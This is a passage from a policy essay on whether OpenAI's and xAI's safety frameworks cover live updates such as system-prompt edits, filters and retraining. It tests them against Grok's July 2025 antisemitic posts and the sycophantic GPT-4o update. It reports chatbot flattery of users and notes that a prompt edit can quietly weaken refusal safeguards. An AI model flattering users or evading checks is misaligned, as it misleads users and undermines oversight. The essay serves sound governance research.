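OpenAI's framework best supports this view where it sets its scope, which is "any new or updated deployment" that meets two further conditions. "Deployment" is a broader word than "model" and naturally includes the prompt, filters and tools that go live with the weights, so a live update to any of them produces an updated deployment.

The further conditions narrow this a great deal. The deployment must have a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, and the risks that go with that threshold must be ones that no existing Safeguards Report addresses. A Safeguards Report is an internal document that lists the ways a severe harm could come about in a deployment, the safeguards against each, and the evidence that they work. For a deployment $d$ and a threshold $t$, the rule is

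$$\text{covered}(d) \iff \text{updated}(d)\ \wedge\ \exists\, t:\ \text{plausible}(d,t)\ \wedge\ \neg\,\text{addressed}(d,t).$$

(Read "updated" as "new or updated".) Three invented prompt edits show how it works:

- OpenAI makes a weak model's tone warmer. The deployment is an updated one, but the model has no plausible chance of reaching a threshold, so the framework does not apply.
- OpenAI makes the same edit to a model that has already crossed the High threshold for biology. The model has reached a threshold, but the existing report still addresses the risks, because its safeguards work as before. Again the framework does not apply.
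- OpenAI deletes an instruction to decline detailed questions about pathogens, and the report had counted that instruction as a safeguard. The report no longer addresses the risk, so the framework applies.

The strongest argument for this view is that the rule, if it worked like this in practice, would cover only the prompt edits that matter for severe risk. Requiring a full assessment for every change of tone would waste the time of the people who assess biological and cyber risks.

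OpenAI gives four examples of covered deployments, and two of them relate to live updates. One is a significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, releasing its weights or adding significant new features. The change counts if it makes the existing reports "no longer reasonably applicable". My third invented edit would fit this example, although the changes OpenAI lists are all much larger than a deleted sentence.

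The other example is an incremental update, or a distilled model, with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A footnote adds that a model made by distilling, fine-tuning or compressing one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless OpenAI has reason to believe the new model's capability has increased significantly. The word "unexpectedly" is awkward because a company has to run some tests on the new version to discover an increase it did not expect. The framework does not make clear which tests an ordinary update gets before anyone decides whether the framework applies.

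OpenAI wrote the framework with frequent updates in mind. It gives the faster pace of releases as a reason for "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests that estimate whether a model may have crossed a threshold. It uses slower, deeper studies, such as laboratory trials or expert red-teaming, to check from time to time that the automated tests are sound. Every covered model goes through the automated tests before deployment, and the results go to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI also expects most deployments to reuse safeguards it has already tested. So an update can fall under the framework without being delayed for long.

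The framework also has a rule for what happens after release. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it commits to checking the information and reviewing whether the safeguards are sufficient. The rule applies whatever caused the failure, so it would cover a prompt edit that broke a safeguard, but only after someone had found evidence of the failure.

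OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. OpenAI does not say who must refer such cases to the group, and an engineer who considers an edit stylistic has no reason to refer it.

### The argument from worst-case testing

A defender of the frameworks can also argue that developers' tests already cover most prompt edits before they are written. OpenAI's capability tests try to measure what a determined attacker could get out of the model, rather than what the public version of ChatGPT does. OpenAI therefore tests with the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds (software that helps a model use tools and carry out long tasks) and, if necessary, a version of the model that almost never refuses.

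In the earlier notation, let $K_\theta(s,c)$ be the amount of help that a model with weights $\theta$, system prompt $s$ and other text $c$ gives towards some severe harm, and let

$$K^*_\theta = \max_{s,\,c} K_\theta(s,c)$$

be the most help that any prompt and context could extract. If the developer replaces $s$ with $s'$, then $K_\theta(s',c) \le K^*_\theta$ for every $c$, because the maximum already covers $s'$. So if $K^*_\theta$ lies below the threshold $T$, no edit to the prompt can carry the deployment past it. Retraining is different, since the new weights $\theta'$ have their own maximum, which may be higher. A new tool can also raise the maximum by making possible contexts that did not exist before. This is roughly how the Preparedness Framework divides things up. It mentions incremental model updates and significant new features, but not new wording.

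The argument is valid, but no developer can measure $K^*_\theta$. Testers find $\hat K_\theta \le K^*_\theta$, the most help they managed to extract. Suppose $T = 100$. A new prompt is very unlikely to close the gap to $T$ if testers reach 40, but it might if they reach 95. OpenAI sensibly treats any single measurement as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use, and so acknowledges that the margin matters. The Frontier Governance Framework has nearly the same caveat.

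The argument from worst-case testing no longer applies once a model has crossed the threshold ($K^*_\theta > T$). Public safety then depends on refusals, filters and monitors, which a live update can weaken without changing the weights. Defenders of the view must rely on the rule about Safeguards Reports, which works only if someone compares each edit with the report. As models have become more capable, worst-case testing has therefore become a weaker reason not to worry about prompt edits.

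### A change-control rule among the security measures

An appendix to the Preparedness Framework contains the strictest requirement for live updates in any of the three documents. It lists a formal change-management process among the security practices that OpenAI "will require" for High-capability models. Staff must authorise, document, test and approve all modifications to "systems, applications, and infrastructure" before deployment. More than one person should approve changes to critical infrastructure, and the company must be able to roll changes back.

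Read literally, this rule covers every kind of live update in the previous section, because the system prompt and the code that assembles it are both part of an application. It applies even if nobody has shown that the change could increase severe risk. If OpenAI applies the rule to ChatGPT's prompt for its strongest models, an edit like the one at xAI in February 2025 would violate it.

The context suggests a narrower reading, because OpenAI introduces these controls as protection against "external and internal adversaries", and the items around this one concern stolen weights, staff access and vulnerable software. A security team could meet the requirement by checking that a new prompt came from an authorised employee and did not give attackers a way into the system. The sentence does not require the tests to examine how the model behaves. The appendix also describes its examples of safeguards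 as illustrative, although its wording about security controls is firmer. I think the rule covers who may change a live system but only weakly covers whether the change does harm.

### What the Frontier Governance Framework adds

The second document ties its rules on updates to the Model Report, which records how OpenAI assessed a model's "systemic" risks (its term for the severe risks that the two laws address) and what it did about them. For covered models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will complete a new risk assessment and update the report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting those risks "has been materially undermined".

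OpenAI gives three examples of when this could happen: further post-training might materially change the model's capabilities, the model's use or its integration into OpenAI's systems might materially increase risk, or a serious incident might occur. The second example supports the view because it doesn't require new weights. Connecting a chatbot to a new tool is clearly an integration, and a system prompt is arguably part of how OpenAI integrates the model into ChatGPT.

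Another passage strengthens this rule. When OpenAI decides that a model's risks are acceptable, it records a justification, including the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification "may no longer hold". A team could write there that the conclusion depends on a certain filter or instruction. Anyone who later removed that safeguard would then have reasonable, documented grounds to believe that the basis for the conclusion was gone. However, OpenAI has not committed to a particular level of detail, so its justifications may not be that specific.

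The document also has a timetable. Once every six months, OpenAI will determine whether to update the Model Report for its most capable frontier models. It will not consider an update necessary in any of these cases:

1. The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
2. OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
3. The model counts as similarly safe or safer under an appendix to the EU's Code of Practice.

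The first exception is a problem for anyone who relies on the timetable to catch live updates. OpenAI could rewrite a chatbot's prompt twenty times in six months and replace a filter without changing the chatbot's capabilities. The check would still take place, but under OpenAI's wording the result would be that no update is necessary. However, I think the exceptions limit only the scheduled check, and the rule about an undermined basis still applies to the filter, because the two rules are in separate paragraphs and the exceptions come straight after the timetable.

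Finally, OpenAI "may from time to time" run "light touch evaluations". These are smaller tests, separate from any full assessment, run at appropriate trigger points to see whether it needs more mitigations or a new report. Those points "may include" the release of an updated model, or reason to believe that a model's risk profile may have materially changed. The second trigger is broad, because a risk profile includes safeguards as well as capabilities, and reason to believe that it may have changed is enough. But the word "may" makes both the tests and the listed triggers optional, so the clause only permits what OpenAI could do anyway.

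### xAI's yearly assessment and four trigger points

xAI's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework took effect on 30 June 2026. In it, xAI (2026) promises a full assessment of the systemic risks of its frontier models at least once a year. Between those assessments, it "may also conduct" smaller evaluations at appropriate trigger points, which "may include":

1. the release of an updated model;
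2. a serious incident;
3. a material increase in risk from the model's use or its integration into xAI's systems;
4. reason to believe that the basis for accepting the model's systemic risks has materially changed.

xAI's wording closely resembles OpenAI's in places, but two of OpenAI's firmer triggers, a serious incident and a riskier integration, are optional at xAI. If the basis for an assessment is undermined, OpenAI conducts a new one, at least for models subject to the AI Act, whereas xAI's corresponding trigger leads to a smaller, optional evaluation.

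A defender of xAI's framework could cite two firmer passages. In the first, xAI calls its evaluations "a precondition for release of our models for public use". If each retrained version of Grok counts as a model and putting it online counts as a release, then each version must be evaluated first. But xAI also has a specific rule for releasing an updated model, and that rule uses the word "may". The specific rule would be redundant if the general precondition already covered updated models, so the precondition probably applies only to new ones.

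In the second passage, xAI promises to take appropriate measures to ensure that systemic risks "are and will remain acceptable" before it proceeds with a model's development, marketing or use. This is the widest promise in the document, and it extends past launch, because the risks must "remain" acceptable and use continues for as long as the chatbot is online. On a generous reading, it obliges xAI to monitor anything that could make the risks unacceptable, including the system prompt. But xAI chooses the measures, and it says only that it "may" carry out one of those it names, another round of risk assessment.

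### The clauses side by side

None of these triggers mentions system prompts, and none of the clauses sets a minimum testing time or requires a staged rollout. OpenAI lists gradual deployment to wider groups of users as a possible safeguard, and xAI says it may limit some features to trusted parties. These are options for reducing risk in a release, and neither company has to use them for an update.

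| Developer and clause | What triggers it | Verb | System prompts named in the trigger? | Minimum testing time or staged rollout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework: scope | A new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing report addresses | "applies" | No | Neither, though automated tests come before deployment |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework: failing safeguards | Reasonable evidence that safeguards are not working as expected | "will" | No | Neither |
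| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework: change management | Any modification to systems, applications or infrastructure, for High-capability models | "will require" | No | Neither, though testing, approval and a rollback procedure are compulsory |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework: report updates | Reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks has gone | "will" | No | Neither |
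| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework: scheduled check | Six months | "will", with three exceptions | No | Neither |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework: light touch evaluations | An updated model, or a possible change in risk profile | "may" | No | Neither |
| xAI: full assessment | One year | "will" | No | Neither |
| xAI: trigger points | An updated model, a serious incident, a riskier use or integration, or a changed basis for accepting the risks | "may" | No | Neither |

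A defender of the frameworks could fairly say that the fourth column proves little, since OpenAI's triggers do not name filters either, yet a weakened filter could easily meet their conditions. The verbs are a bigger problem. They are mostly firm only when the trigger is a scheduled date or a finding that risk has already risen, with the change-management rule as the one clear exception. Both companies use "may" for the release of an updated model, the simple event that a live update would most obviously match.

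There is some sign that OpenAI does more in practice than the text of its safety framework requires. Its safety page lists a safety document for an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra, so the company publishes safety documents for updates as well as for entirely new models. However, no entry from 7 October to 9 November concerns a prompt edit to a model already in use.

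### Grok's code change of July 2025 under today's rules

xAI's code update of 7 July 2025 left Grok's weights alone, brought back old instructions and led to antisemitic posts. Suppose xAI made the same change now, with its 2026 framework in force. The yearly assessment would almost certainly miss it. The instructions were live for 16 hours, and a year has 8,760, so an assessment at a random moment would have about a 0.2% chance of falling while they were in place. The four trigger points do a little better.

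1. "The release of an updated model" probably fails at "model". xAI does refer to its "frontier AI models, such as Grok", and Grok is the name of the product as well as of the model, so one could argue that changing the product updates the model. But xAI's third trigger separates the model from "xAI's systems", into which the company integrates it. The faulty code belonged to those systems.
2. "A serious incident" could apply by the morning of 8 July, when staff noticed the posts. It could not have applied before the release, because the incident was the result of the release.
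3. The third trigger applies at "integrations", since the change was in software that prepared the bot's input. It probably fails at "materially increase risk". The risks in question are those of mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and xAI describes the last as the misuse of highly manipulative models in ways that could cause large-scale harm. On xAI's account, nobody was misusing Grok.
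4. The fourth fails at "reason to believe" on the night of the update. No one at xAI seems to have known that the old instructions were back. It might apply the next day, if hateful posts to a large audience count towards a systemic risk.

Existing frameworks arguably do reach deployment updates. xAI writes that severe harm may affect fundamental rights or society as a whole, and a bot that praises Hitler in public has some bearing on both. Even so, the framework says only what "may" follow from each trigger, so it would have permitted an evaluation of the code change without requiring one.

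xAI's rules on incidents fit the case better. They list public comments on X among the channels through which the company may learn of a problem, and they allow xAI to shut a system down temporarily while it works out a more targeted response. This is close to what xAI did on 8 July 2025, when it switched the bot off and then deleted the old instructions. The 2026 framework therefore describes the clean-up fairly well. It would not have obliged anyone to test the code on the evening of 7 July.

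OpenAI's rules would give a different result if OpenAI had made the same mistake with its own chatbot. Under the Preparedness Framework, the change would clearly count as an "updated deployment", because that phrase does not depend on what "model" means. But the change would not meet the clause's "capability threshold" condition, because instructions not to fear giving offence do not help a model make weapons or break into computers. Under the Frontier Governance Framework's rule on report updates, the change would count as one of the "integrations" but would not "materially increase risk", the same condition it fails to meet under xAI's rule.

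The change-management rule, however, would have applied to the code update before release and without any finding about risk, provided that the model was above the High threshold. Staff would have had to authorise, document, test and approve the update. A reviewer who read the full text that the new code sent to the model might well have noticed the old instructions, but one who only checked that the program ran might have missed them. In this test, the change-management rule, which OpenAI wrote for security, comes closest to preventing the failure. xAI's framework has no equivalent, though the company may have such a process internally, since it bases its security on recognised standards and outside audits.

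### The GPT-4o update of April 2025 under today's rules

OpenAI retrained GPT-4o for its April 2025 update. The retrained model, HH, was more sycophantic but had no new dangerous capability that anyone has reported. OpenAI had already published its current Preparedness Framework when it released HH, so the update is a real test of that framework.

HH was both an "updated deployment" and an "incremental update", but it did not meet the clause's condition of "significant increases in capability", because flattery is a change in behavior that need not make a model more capable. The footnote on fine-tuned models supports the same conclusion. When OpenAI published the framework, it said its evaluations had so far shown that even its most advanced models were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. GPT-4o was therefore below the High threshold, and a further-trained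 version would ordinarily need no additional safety measures. The change-management rule did not apply for the same reason, and it would not have helped much, since OpenAI had tested and approved HH through its usual process.

HH might fall under another of OpenAI's examples, "every frontier model" that it plans to deploy externally, though OpenAI's account of the episode doesn't make clear whether HH counted as one. Even if it did, the automated tests would have looked for biological, chemical and cyber capabilities and for the ability to speed up AI research. HH could have passed all of them and still praised the soggy cereal cafe. OpenAI had deliberately left persuasion out of the framework, on the ground that it does not meet the definition of severe harm, and said it would study the models' effects on emotional well-being elsewhere. On a generous reading, HH therefore satisfies only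 the first two of the three questions that decide coverage.

The Frontier Governance Framework, which did not exist at the time, comes closer to covering HH. Its rule on report updates gives an example that mentions "further post-training", which describes HH, but the example also requires that "capabilities materially change", and HH does not meet that condition. The general test is whether the basis for accepting systemic risk no longer holds, which leaves open whether sycophancy could trigger an update.

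The lower bar for severe harm makes this question more serious than it is under the Preparedness Framework. A flattering chatbot with 500 million weekly users could conceivably cause fifty deaths if it encouraged some of them to stop their medication. But the definition requires a "single incident", and sycophancy harms people in separate conversations. OpenAI uses the word "including" before the figure of fifty deaths, so the definition might cover accumulated harm. I would not put much weight on this, because the law is aimed at catastrophes, and the categories don't describe many separate tragedies.

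Harmful manipulation is the nearest category. OpenAI defines it as risks from the "strategic distortion of human behavior", with influence operations and election interference as examples. HH doesn't fit this definition because nobody at OpenAI or among its users was using the flattery strategically to steer the public. Even if sycophancy counts as manipulation, OpenAI says that many of these risks are best handled by monitoring after deployment instead of by evaluating the model beforehand, which would favour the same approach for HH.

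The six-monthly check would probably have missed HH, which some users had for about five days. GG, the somewhat sycophantic version that OpenAI restored, is a fairer test because OpenAI did not release a less validating default until August, and a check might well have come due before then. But if GG's capabilities had not materially changed since the last report, the first exception would have allowed OpenAI to leave the report unchanged.

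The remaining provision covers light-touch evaluations. HH was "the release of an updated model" on any reading, so it meets the trigger. The clause falls short only because the word "may" makes the evaluation optional. If OpenAI had chosen to run one, its purpose would have been to identify systemic risks, and testing for sycophancy would again have been optional.

The GPT-4o update comes closest to full coverage under xAI's framework. xAI treats sycophancy as a "concerning propensity" that could make loss of control more likely, and says it trains its models against sycophancy and carefully measures their tendency towards it. Had xAI released HH, the update would have met every condition of the first trigger point, and the evaluation could have included a measure of sycophancy, which OpenAI's tests lacked. If the framework said "will" instead of "may", xAI would have had to evaluate HH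 before or soon after its release, with a good chance of finding the problem.

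## The view that prompt edits belong to ordinary product review

Someone can agree that safety frameworks don't cover most prompt edits and think they shouldn't. On this view, the frameworks exist to prevent catastrophes, and a company should check its chatbot's tone and manners as it checks the rest of its product. A prompt edit would go to the framework's experts only if it affected a safeguard against a severe risk.

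No developer seems to have argued for this view in general terms, so one has to infer it from what companies did and what their documents cover. OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o episode with new rules for product launches and did not change its Preparedness Framework. In an engineering post, Anthropic promised tighter control of Claude Code's prompt. Six weeks after Grok's antisemitic posts, xAI (2025) published a Risk Management Framework that dealt mainly with malicious use and loss of control. These choices fit the view, though they may only reflect which team wrote which document.

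### Why the frameworks set a high bar

The frameworks' definitions of severe harm exclude almost any harm that a change of tone could cause. xAI's 2025 framework focused on events causing more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, a threshold close to that in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a higher threshold, and OpenAI explains in a footnote that it wanted the most severe risks to "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". OpenAI addresses lesser harms through its other safety work.

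OpenAI also has five criteria for the risks it tracks most closely, and a risk must meet all of them. Sycophancy of the kind ChatGPT showed in April 2025 does poorly:

- **Plausible.** There must be an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm. One can imagine flattery contributing to many deaths, but the reported cases are far below the scale OpenAI has in mind.
- **Measurable.** Sycophancy probably passes. xAI uses a test for it that Anthropic introduced.
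- **Severe.** Sycophancy fails on the harm reported so far.
- **Net new.** The outcome must have been out of reach with the tools of 2021. Bad advice from a flatterer is nothing new, although a flatterer with hundreds of millions of listeners is.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** The harm must be felt at once or be impossible to put right. OpenAI could restore an older model, but a user who had stopped taking medication might already be ill.

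The practical argument for a narrow scope is that experts on severe risk have little time to spare. For example, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before from a few days of test results. Few people can judge such results, and they have no special insight into whether a chatbot sounds too warm. However, OpenAI hasn't said how many such experts it has or how long a review takes, so outsiders cannot tell how much more of their time a wider scope would take.

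OpenAI has moved persuasion out of its safety framework. In April 2025 it said it would handle this risk through its Model Spec, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its existing guidelines on development and use. This is a precedent for handling a risk outside the framework, although persuasion is a capability and most prompt edits concern style.

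The blogger thezvi criticized the decision in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, granting that persuasion partly calls for a response from society but arguing that OpenAI should still track it. Harm from persuasion may be hard to undo, because people who have been persuaded may not want it undone. OpenAI also wrote the definition of severe harm itself, so a risk can fall outside the definition and still be serious. Thirteen months later, OpenAI included harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework.

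The scope argument also assumes that someone can tell a stylistic edit from one that matters for severe risk. This is often easy, but the same file may contain both kinds of instruction. xAI's 2025 framework lists system prompts among its safeguards because they contain high-priority instructions to refuse dangerous requests. At the time, xAI relied on its basic refusal policy to prevent misuse for cyberattacks. An xAI engineer who shortened the prompt to make Grok livelier could therefore have accidentally weakened a safeguard. Leaving most edits to product review is reasonable only if a reviewer first checks whether each edit affects a safeguard, which should take far less time than a full assessment.

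### What OpenAI promised in May 2025

A product reviewer needs a standard, and OpenAI has one in its Model Spec. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI revises the Model Spec often. In October 2025 it added guidance on users who show signs of delusions or mania, and on behaviour that could make people emotionally reliant on the assistant. It added principles for teenagers that December, and in August 2026 it clarified how the assistant should handle false premises.

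What OpenAI lacked in April 2025 was a process that made the standard count. OpenAI admitted that its review of general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its review of the safety risks it tracked. It made these promises:

1. Staff would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block the launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good.
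2. Hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
3. In some cases, volunteers would try a model before launch in an opt-in "alpha" phase.
4. Tests for sycophancy would become part of the deployment process, and OpenAI would get better at testing whether models followed the Model Spec.
5. OpenAI would announce updates to the models in ChatGPT, "subtle" or not, and explain their known limitations.

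The first promise directly addresses the GPT-4o failure, because expert testers had felt that something was off and OpenAI had overruled them. But the promises are mostly about launches and models, and it is unclear whether an edited prompt counts as either. OpenAI came closest to covering prompts in a separate statement that it would "try to communicate even subtle changes" that meaningfully affect how people interact with ChatGPT. That would include many prompt edits, but it concerns announcing changes rather than testing them.

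### What became of the promises

The promise of notice is the easiest to check. The table shows changes to the behaviour or default settings of existing ChatGPT models that OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists from May 2025 to May 2026. It also includes GPT-5.3 Instant, which OpenAI presented as an update to its most-used model.

| Date of change | What changed | Part changed, if stated | When OpenAI gave notice | Limitations or faults stated |
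|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May 2025 | GPT-4o calls the image tool more reliably | System prompt | At release | None |
| About the start of June 2025 | o4-mini's answers change in length | A new version of the model | At the rollback, 6 June | A rise in content flags |
| 3 October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant responds better to users in distress | Training | At release | None |
| 10 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Thinking spends less time on answers | Default setting | 4 February | One level lowered by mistake |
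| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes more conversational | System prompt | At release | None |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant takes a more measured tone | Not stated | At release | None |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant gives fewer caveats and dead ends | New model | At release | None |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant uses fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe" | Not stated | At release | None |
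| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant's answers become shorter and easier to read | Not stated | At release | None, though the canvas feature was withdrawn |

OpenAI has kept this promise fairly well. It announced the February 2026 update even though Sam Altman called it "Not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*. It sometimes announces prompt edits too, as in the entries for 12 May and 22 January, but neither entry gives the new wording or describes any tests. Three other entries do not make clear whether OpenAI changed the prompt or the weights.

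The cut in thinking time was a clear lapse. OpenAI meant to lower two of the settings that control how long GPT-5.2 Thinking works on an answer, but accidentally lowered a third, Extended, as well. People who had chosen Extended got less thinking time than they had asked for until OpenAI corrected and explained the mistake 25 days later. An announcement on 10 January might have helped users notice the cut sooner.

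OpenAI has done less well at disclosing limitations. In June 2025 it warned that a voice update could cause odd variations in pitch and, rarely, sounds resembling adverts or background music. Its 2026 tone updates came with no such warnings. The May 2026 note doesn't mention sycophancy, although Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes a remark, apparently from someone at OpenAI, that the new version was less sycophantic. If the remark is right, OpenAI was still paying attention to sycophancy a year after the promise, but users would not have learned this from the release notes.

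Release notes are poor evidence on the other promises. They would not normally mention a launch that OpenAI blocked, and they don't record how much weight OpenAI gave hands-on testers. None of the notes for the tone updates mentions an alpha phase, but OpenAI had promised one only for some cases. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that problems of tone and flow do not always show up in benchmarks, the same lesson it drew in 2025. It also said the update directly reflected user feedback, the kind of evidence that had misled it then. It is unknown whether expert testers had the final say this time.

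The o4-mini case is the best sign of a working process outside the safety framework. OpenAI's automated monitoring detected an increase in flagged content, and the company withdrew the new version less than a week after deploying it. But the monitoring detected this only after launch, and the notes did not mention the new version until OpenAI withdrew it.

More recently, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) have dozens of entries between 21 September and 30 October 2026, on everything from flashcards to payment methods, but none is about a change to a system prompt. The note on GPT-6.1 Terra mostly covers who can use the model and where. OpenAI may have made no prompt edits worth announcing in those weeks, but outsiders can't check because it doesn't publish ChatGPT's prompts.

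The table lists nine changes in just over a year. Checking whether each one affected a safeguard would put little strain on scarce safety experts if each check took an hour. But the true number of edits may be much higher, and a full assessment of each would take longer.

### What other developers publish

*Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared eight developers in November 2025. Anthropic and xAI published system prompts. The other six, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, showed no transparency about the prompts of their frontier systems. xAI's repository included prompts for Grok on its own site and on X, as well as text that xAI inserted before API requests. But Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, called Anthropic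 the only major lab to publish the prompts of its chat systems. He may not have counted xAI as a major lab, or xAI's practice may have changed since November 2025.

Willison (2024) reported in *Anthropic Release Notes* that Anthropic promised in August 2024 to log future changes to its prompts. Two years later, the company was still publishing both current and past prompts. A voluntary promise can therefore last, at least when outsiders are watching and keeping it is only a small burden on the company.

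Publishing system prompts lets anyone compare versions. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, built a public archive that shows every difference between them. When Anthropic moved from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, it added a long section against reproducing lyrics, told Claude to avoid the word "genuinely", and barred guidance on making illegal drugs. According to an AI-written summary in the archive, Anthropic also dropped lines meant to discourage users from becoming dependent on Claude. A reviewer concerned with emotional reliance would want to know why, but would not have noticed such a change at a company that keeps its prompts private.

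However, the published text omits the prompts for Claude Code and for Cowork, another Anthropic product, as well as blocks of text that the software adds for particular tools. Willison noticed that the published prompt no longer included the rules on when Claude may end an abusive conversation. Claude's replies to him still described such rules and placed them in one of those blocks, though a model's account of its own instructions can be wrong.

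Anthropic also reveals more about what its chat prompts contain than about how it reviews them. Its page on the prompts describes no tests or approvals. A writer for O'Reilly, a technology publisher, noticed many quick fixes in Claude's prompt and wondered whether Anthropic added them one at a time or tested them in batches.

For Claude Code, besides the tests it promised in April 2026, Anthropic wrote guidance to ensure that a change meant for one model reaches only that model. The length limit it had just withdrawn had affected three models. That July, members of the Claude Code team told Willison that people still review critical changes by hand, while automated review increasingly handles the outer layers of the product. The team had also recently cut the system prompt by 80%, because newer models did better with fewer examples and prohibitions. Anthropic has not published test results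 for that cut, which would be a good test of its April promises.

The interview also shows a weakness of product review. The team gives new features to Anthropic's own staff first and releases only those that staff keep using. That is sensible for a programming tool, but continued use could be a poor test of a chatbot that people consult about their lives, because they may keep returning to one that flatters them. Even the Model Spec's goals include both preventing serious harm and protecting the company from legal and reputational harm (OpenAI, 2025). These goals usually agree, but protecting the company's reputation gives it little reason to prevent harms that nobody notices.

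The main objection to relying on product review is that no one can hold a company to it. A developer can abandon a promise it made in a blog post without telling anyone, and if the review is private, users may never find out. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a Future of Life Institute finding that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments as their models became more powerful. The same objection applies to voluntary safety frameworks, which companies can also rewrite. But California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and OpenAI's framework does not include promises about ChatGPT's personality.

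### Prompts as quick repairs

When a chatbot misbehaves, the prompt is often the fastest thing a developer can change, as OpenAI's Sunday-night edit to ChatGPT showed. Companies fix faults this way so often that Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, suggested reading a system prompt as a list of things the model used to do before it was told not to. If every edit had to wait for a safety assessment, many fixes would be delayed.

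A simple comparison shows when this matters. Let $h$ be the harm that a known fault does per hour and $d$ the number of hours a review takes. Let $q$ be the chance that the review catches a defect in the new wording, and $L$ the harm that defect would have done. Leaving aside the cost of staff time, the review is worth waiting for if

$$qL > hd.$$

Suppose a fault spoils 1,000 conversations an hour. If reviewing the repair takes 24 hours, waiting for it lets the fault spoil 24,000 conversations. If the review has a 5% chance of catching a defect that would have spoiled 100,000, it prevents 5,000 spoiled conversations on average, so the company should publish the repair first and review it afterwards. If the edit only makes the chatbot chattier, there is no fault to repair, so $h = 0$ and waiting does no harm to users.

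The argument from speed is therefore strong only for urgent repairs. The prompt edits that caused Grok's failures in February and May 2025 did not fix any urgent fault that xAI has described. Claude Code's length limit addressed a real annoyance, but Anthropic had spent weeks testing it, so waiting another day or two would have made little difference. A company could have a fast route for emergencies and still require review of ordinary edits. Urgent repairs also need to be checked again. In July 2025, xAI had to reword its fix to Grok 4's prompt soon after publishing it.

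Developers also argue that real use reveals faults that tests miss. OpenAI wrote that "real-world use helps us spot problems" such as subtle changes in tone or style, and that its tests would sometimes lag behind what it learned in practice. xAI went further and called Grok's presence on X, where anyone can read its replies and the company monitors them, an "accelerant" for finding and reducing risks.

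Experience partly supports both companies, because users quickly noticed Grok's remarks about South Africa and ChatGPT's flattery. But those users had already received the bad answers, and early discovery does not always lead to an early fix, as xAI's slow response in July 2025 showed. An opt-in trial would still provide evidence from real use, while exposing far fewer people, all of whom would have agreed to take part.

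xAI's claim also applies only to what Grok says in public. In the same framework, the company observes that most people use AI in private, which makes reports from third parties less useful than they are on social media. A hateful post on X has thousands of potential critics. If a chatbot tells one person that a reckless plan is brilliant, the only witness is the person it has just pleased, and users in OpenAI's A/B test preferred the flattering version.

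## The view that the frameworks leave a gap

The critics' complaint is about the instructions and filters that developers count as protection against severe risks. If a framework lists such a safeguard but has no rule on who may change it, the framework leaves a gap in the area it is meant to cover. Critics can still agree that product review is the right place to check a chatbot's tone. No single critic seems to have made the whole argument. Its parts come from researchers who study insider threats, members of the US Congress and outside reviewers of the frameworks.

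### System prompts in xAI's frameworks

xAI published versions of its framework in August 2025, December 2025 and June 2026. All three list system prompts among the safeguards against malicious use, next to safety training and filters. None of them says who may edit a prompt, who must approve the edit or which tests staff must run again afterwards.

| Version | What the system prompt is for | What the access and security rules protect | Who may edit a prompt | Tests required after an edit |
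|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, August 2025 | Refusing dangerous requests; not deceiving users | "Critical model information", against theft | Not stated | None |
| xAI, December 2025 | Refusing dangerous requests; not deceiving users | The same, with role-based access controls to stop unauthorised transfer | Not stated | None |
| xAI, June 2026 | Refusing dangerous requests | Weights, personal data and user content | Not stated | None, though xAI "may" run smaller evaluations at certain trigger points |

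xAI describes the purpose of its 2026 access rules as protecting data and content. A generous reader could extend them to prompts, because they apply to xAI's "AI services and processing systems" and give each person only the access their job requires. Right after the list of safeguards, all three versions add that xAI may change its approach to make improvements.

The omission matters because xAI's test results depend on the prompt. In both 2025 versions, xAI's criterion for deploying a system was that it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Suppose Grok answered 4% of them with its launch prompt and filters, and a later edit to the prompt raised the figure to 7%. The live system would no longer meet the criterion, but nobody would have had to rerun the test. The June 2026 version no longer gives the 1-in-20 limit, so an outsider would not know what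 counted as failing.

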